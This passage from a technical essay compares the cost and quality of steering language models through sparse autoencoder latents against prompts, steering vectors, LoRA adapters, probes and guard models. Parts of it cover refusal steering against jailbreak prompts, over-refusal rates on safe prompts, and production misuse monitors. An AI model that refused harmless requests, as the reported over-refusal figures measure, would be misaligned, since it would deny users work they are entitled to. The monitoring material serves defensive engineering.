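| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school maths, GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

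The steered model refused many more of Wild Guard's unsafe prompts than the model with the system prompt did. It also refused fewer of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The system prompt worked better on average against multi-turn attacks, although it failed almost completely on one of the five topics, instructions for making a Molotov cocktail.

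The loss on MMLU and GSM8K is harder to accept than the extra refusals, because the steered model answered more benchmark questions wrongly without refusing any. Extra refusals are also hard to justify when most users are harmless. If one request in 100 were unsafe and Wild Guard's rates held, clamping the latent to 10 would wrongly refuse about 106 more safe requests for each additional unsafe one it stopped. Wild Guard's safe prompts imitate jailbreaks, so the model would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary safe requests, but the ratio would have to be far lower to be acceptable.

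A broader benchmark points the same way. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Each method had to work a concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

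score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of its three components is zero, so fluent answers that ignore the concept score zero, as does gibberish that repeats it. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. SAE latents scored below vectors computed from labelled examples. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) reports averages of about 0.9 for prompting and 0.2 for SAEs, out of a maximum of 2.

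Louapre then tried to get a better result from one carefully chosen latent. He wanted Llama 3.1 8B to mention the Eiffel Tower constantly, in imitation of Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's 2024 demonstration of steering Claude 3 Sonnet towards the Golden Gate Bridge. On 400 prompts, a 47-word instruction scored 1.67, while adding a fixed amount of the latent scored 0.44.

The steered answers varied more in quality than their average scores suggest. Their mean scores were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An answer with those scores would have a harmonic mean of 1.0, more than twice the 0.44 Louapre measured, so many answers must have failed badly on at least one criterion. One cause is that different prompts need different steering strengths. When asked "Who are you?", the model played the tower convincingly at a strength of 8 but produced repetitive gibberish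 at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11. A provider that retried either question at the wrong strength would mostly pay for more failed answers.

Some improvements took almost no extra computation. Clamping the latent made the model mention the tower more often than adding a fixed amount did, without making the text less fluent. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words improved fluency. Steering eight latents across four layers brought little further improvement, and the prompted model still performed much better.

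### Where steering has done better

Several studies report better results from SAE steering. Their test conditions differ from those above in ways that matter to a provider.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the base versions of two Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step reasoning on school maths problems. A constant edit often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie reduced the strength at each generated token t:

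α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here α is the initial strength, while ω and k control how quickly it falls. In the maths tests, the strength fell from several hundred to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, so the edit started the reasoning and then nearly stopped. Steering one latent this way outperformed steering with the mean difference between activations with and without worked examples.

The result applies to models that had not yet learned to reason step by step when asked. Xie left the instruction-tuned model out of the maths tests because its training already included step-by-step reasoning. He also found that steering worked much like adding a guiding token to the prompt, an alternative that needs little compute. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) steered supposed reasoning latents and reported only minimal changes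 on their benchmarks.

Xie tested steering for output format on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The mean-difference vector produced JSON answers 97.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for adding the word "JSON" to the prompt and 43.9% for the best SAE latent. For answers entirely in lower case, the vector succeeded 95.6% of the time, the best latent 92.2%, and a direct instruction 80.0%. Steering can therefore beat an instruction that the model follows unreliably, but the mean-difference vector did better than the best SAE latent in both tests.

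Much depends on when an operator steers. Ding and colleagues built REINS to make Qwen3.5 models refuse disguised harmful requests. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a separate gate reads the prompt's latents and applies REINS only to prompts that look dangerous.

| | Unmodified | REINS on every prompt | REINS with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
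| Explicit refusals of those prompts | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Refusals of similar safe prompts | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench conversation score | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

Steering with the gate kept the safety gain and left ordinary answers almost unaffected, whereas the conversation score fell by more than half without it. O'Brien and colleagues clamped their latent on every request, which probably explains part of the drop in their benchmark scores.

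The size of the safety gain also depends partly on how it was tested. Ding and colleagues used base models, which have little safety training, and revised their harmful prompts until the 4B model answered about 90% of them. On Gemma 3 1B, which has had instruction training, REINS reduced harmful answers from 82.0% to 51.7%. They didn't test a system prompt as a baseline, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would have worked as well.

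REINS requires far more computation than a constant edit. It uses an SAE with 20,480 latents at each of the model's 32 layers, and together the SAEs have 3.4 billion weights, 84% as many as the model. If the gate computes its score from all the latents, the encoders add about 40% to the arithmetic of processing a prompt. If it can compute the score from just its 256 selected latents, the encoder rows it needs take up only 1.3 MB. The server also has to generate twice for each prompt that opens the gate. On an A800 GPU, REINS took 7.8 seconds per harmful prompt.

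The gate opened on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, it would open about 446 times, and 347 of those would be false alarms. The full method would therefore run on about 4.5% of requests, which takes much less compute than steering every request but still adds a significant amount.

Conditional steering doesn't require an SAE. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) includes methods that edit only tokens below a threshold, using directions found without an SAE. Gating's ability to preserve quality therefore supports conditional edits in general.

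### The work of choosing an edit

A latent's label doesn't reliably predict the effect of steering with that latent, though an operator can look the label up in seconds. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by how interpretable their latents were and by how well they steered. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. In a randomly chosen pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

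Labels can also be wrong about what activates a latent. Ma and colleagues took latents that seemed to respond to reasoning and inserted a few of the words that activate them most strongly into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents became active. An operator who used such a latent to trigger steering might steer whenever a user wrote "wait". Conversely, the latents that worked for lower-case text in Xie's test had labels with no obvious connection to it.

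Wang and colleagues amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Choosing the latents that caused the largest changes raised steering scores by 52.5% over an earlier selection method. The measurement needs one normal and one edited forward pass, which takes much less compute than generating and judging whole answers.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected latents using labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept those that also influenced the model's output. With these latents, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B performed nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench, though still worse than prompting. The earlier poor scores therefore came partly from badly chosen latents.

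To make this selection, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each latent and generated 20 answers at each strength, and a judge model scored all 400. With 50 latents, that is 20,000 answers for one site at one layer. The whole experiment took up to 24 hours on an H100 node for most sites. A provider that serves a million answers with one edit can ignore 400 test answers, but for a customer who asks only 1,000 questions, they add about 40% to the number of answers generated.

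Labelled data also removes much of the SAE's advantage over simpler methods. Wu and colleagues needed only 144 short examples per concept to compute a steering vector without an SAE. A language model wrote these for less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept. An operator with examples good enough to select a latent can compute a steering vector directly from them.

Even a good vector needs a suitable strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and vectors found without SAEs. On average across all the strengths they tried, only 11 to 23% of answers were coherent and showed the concept. A tuned service would do better because it would drop the strengths that never work. But the useful range differed so much between concepts that an operator could not reuse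 one concept's setting for another.

Fan and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from an answer's first few tokens whether it would succeed. They used it to choose which strengths to try in full, and reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. The exhaustive search tried 45 strengths, so the classifier-guided search still generated about five answers' worth of text for each prompt. This is a good way to tune an edit before launch, but doing it for every user request would take a lot of compute.

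### Prompts, vectors and adapters compared

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do. An instruction has a serving cost because every generated token attends to it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the KV cache for a 200-token instruction takes up 66 MB. Prefix caching lets requests share the stored copy, but unless the attention code also shares the read, a generation step with 32 concurrent requests reads it 32 times:

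32 × 200 tokens × 320 KiB = 2.1 GB

At 16 bits, Goodfire's 65,536-latent SAE takes up 2.1 GB, almost exactly the amount of data the engine reads for the instruction in a batch of 32 requests. Reading either one lengthens a generation step on eight H100s by about 1.5%. In larger batches the instruction adds more time than the SAE, because its reads grow with the number of requests. With 128 requests, they reach 8.4 GB per step, while the SAE's stay at 2.1 GB. If the engine reads the shared instruction only once per step, the instruction's reads fall to 66 MB for any batch size.

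A constant edit avoids nearly all of this, since its vector is only 16 KiB. Serving the vector takes the same resources whether it came from an SAE or from labelled examples. In the benchmarks of steering tools, the slowdown from applying it was often larger than the 1.5% it saves.

Even if an edit were free, the saving would offset only a small drop in answer quality. Suppose the 200-token instruction adds 1.5% to the cost of generation and produces an acceptable answer 90% of the time. Ignoring checks and preparation, free steering would cost less per acceptable answer only if it succeeded at least 88.7% of the time. None of the comparisons with Auto Steer comes near that margin.

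The margin is wider for long prompts on a busy server. If 128 requests use the same 2,000-token prompt and the engine reads it separately for each one, those reads total 84 GB per step, 60% as much as reading the model. Steering that replaced the whole prompt would then be cheaper even if it succeeded only 56% of the time. But long system prompts usually contain facts and rules, such as a company's refund policy, and a latent for politeness cannot replace those. An engine that reads the prompt once for all requests would also remove most of the saving.

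A LoRA adapter is another way to store a behaviour outside the prompt. For each matrix it modifies, a rank-16 adapter adds 16 weights for every input and every output. Applied to all the matrices in Llama 3.3 70B's layers, it has about 207 million weights, 0.3% as many as the model, and takes up 0.41 GB. Merging it into the model removes the extra computation but, like a folded edit, gives every customer the same behaviour. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so each behaviour needs its own 140 GB copy of the model.

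The table compares what a generation step must read beyond the normal model and conversation, for 32 requests on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | All 32 requests use one setting | Each request has its own setting |
|---|---|---|
| 200-token instruction, separate reads | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 200-token instruction, shared read | 66 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Constant steering vector | 16 KiB | 512 KiB |
| Clamp on one latent | 32 KiB | 1 MiB |
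| Full SAE pass with a dense decoder | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Rank-16 LoRA adapter, kept separate | 0.41 GB | 13 GB |
| Merged adapter or full fine-tuning | Nothing | 32 copies of the model |

Steering vectors have their clearest advantage in the last column. A provider with thousands of customers could give each one a different style, using 16 KiB per style. But the provider could also give each customer a different instruction, which takes no engineering. Prompting and fine-tuning both gave better answers than SAE steering on AxBench, so steering vectors would make sense only for behaviours that respond unusually well to steering.

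At Ember's trial price for the 70B model, a customer who pays by the token would have saved about 18 cents per thousand requests by replacing a 200-token instruction with a latent, and one wrong answer that reached a support desk could easily cost more than that.

### Detecting behaviour without steering

Many operators only need to detect certain events, such as a user sharing personal data or asking for help with a crime. They can read a few SAE latents, train a linear probe on labelled examples, or use a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies the conversation.

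For a conversation with Llama 3.3 70B, the approximate work per token is as follows.

| Detector | Weights | Operations per token | Relative to the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| 15 SAE latents | 122,880 | 245,760 | 0.0002% |
| All 65,536 latents | 0.54 billion | 1.07 billion | 0.8% |
| Separate 8B guard model | 8 billion | 16 billion | 11% |

The first two reuse activations the main model has already computed. The guard model has to process the text again, but it can run on other hardware without access to the main model's activations, and it can apply a written policy that would be hard to express as a direction.

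A probe and a latent take about the same compute to run, so the choice between them depends on accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested concept detection on labelled text that included deliberately misleading examples, such as the right word used in the wrong sense. The difference between mean activations was among the best detectors, and SAE latents were not competitive. They used one latent per concept, chosen by its label.

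Classifiers that combine many latents can do better. In their work on GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations when little computation was available at inference. With more computation, they recommended describing the task to the model in a prompt and applying a probe to the resulting activations. SAE latents may therefore be useful for detection, but an operator with labelled data should train an ordinary probe first and see whether the latents add anything.

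### What providers run in production

The best-known commercial use of SAE latents is at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company that Goodfire had named as an Ember user. In 2025, Goodfire described classifiers it had built with Rakuten to detect personal data in customers' messages. The classifiers had to be trained on synthetic examples because Rakuten could not train on private customer data. They read latents without changing the model's activations, so they do not steer the model.

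Larger providers have published more about probes. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that its research informed probes for detecting misuse in public versions of Gemini. It also reports that probes trained on short conversations can fail on long ones, and that combining a probe with a prompted language model gives good accuracy with little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic likewise combined linear probes with separate classifiers and sent only suspicious exchanges to the stage that needs more computation. The complete system used a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier.

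Anthropic has since built production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* from December 2026. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can still be useful at that level of reliability because a person or a second system can check what it flags, whereas a steering edit changes the answer immediately, so its mistakes reach the user.

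None of these accounts describes steering SAE latents in a live product. The clearest case of a large provider offering this to the public is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic shut down after 24 hours, as Louapre notes. Goodfire sold steering commercially through Ember, which it has since deprecated.

### When each option is cheaper

For most changes of style or behaviour, a prompt is the cheapest choice. It takes minutes to write and test, works on models whose activations the operator cannot access, and usually gave the best answers in the comparisons above. A prompt of a few hundred tokens adds little to the serving cost, so replacing it with steering cannot save much.

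A steering vector becomes cheaper if the model follows an instruction unreliably but responds well to steering, as with lower-case text in Xie's test. It is also attractive if the operator needs many small variations, or needs to intervene only on rare requests that a quick test can identify. An SAE is a good source for the vector when a suitable one already exists and the operator wants to try many concepts without collecting examples for each. If the operator already has examples, a mean-difference vector takes less work to find and often steers better.

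A merged LoRA adapter is worth training when nearly all of a server's traffic needs the same behaviour, because the training cost is spread over many answers and the merged adapter adds nothing to the cost of serving. A separate adapter suits a moderate number of large customers whose needs a prompt or a single steering direction can't meet. Full fine-tuning requires enough traffic to keep a dedicated copy of the model busy.

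A linear probe needs the least computation to detect a known problem, once the operator has labelled examples. A guard model is worth its extra computation when the rules are complicated or change often, especially if a probe first filters out ordinary conversations. Selected SAE latents are useful when examples are scarce or when a person needs to see which concept triggered an alert. Running the full encoder on every token makes sense only if someone will use the complete list of latents, for instance to search live traffic for problems nobody has yet thought to label.
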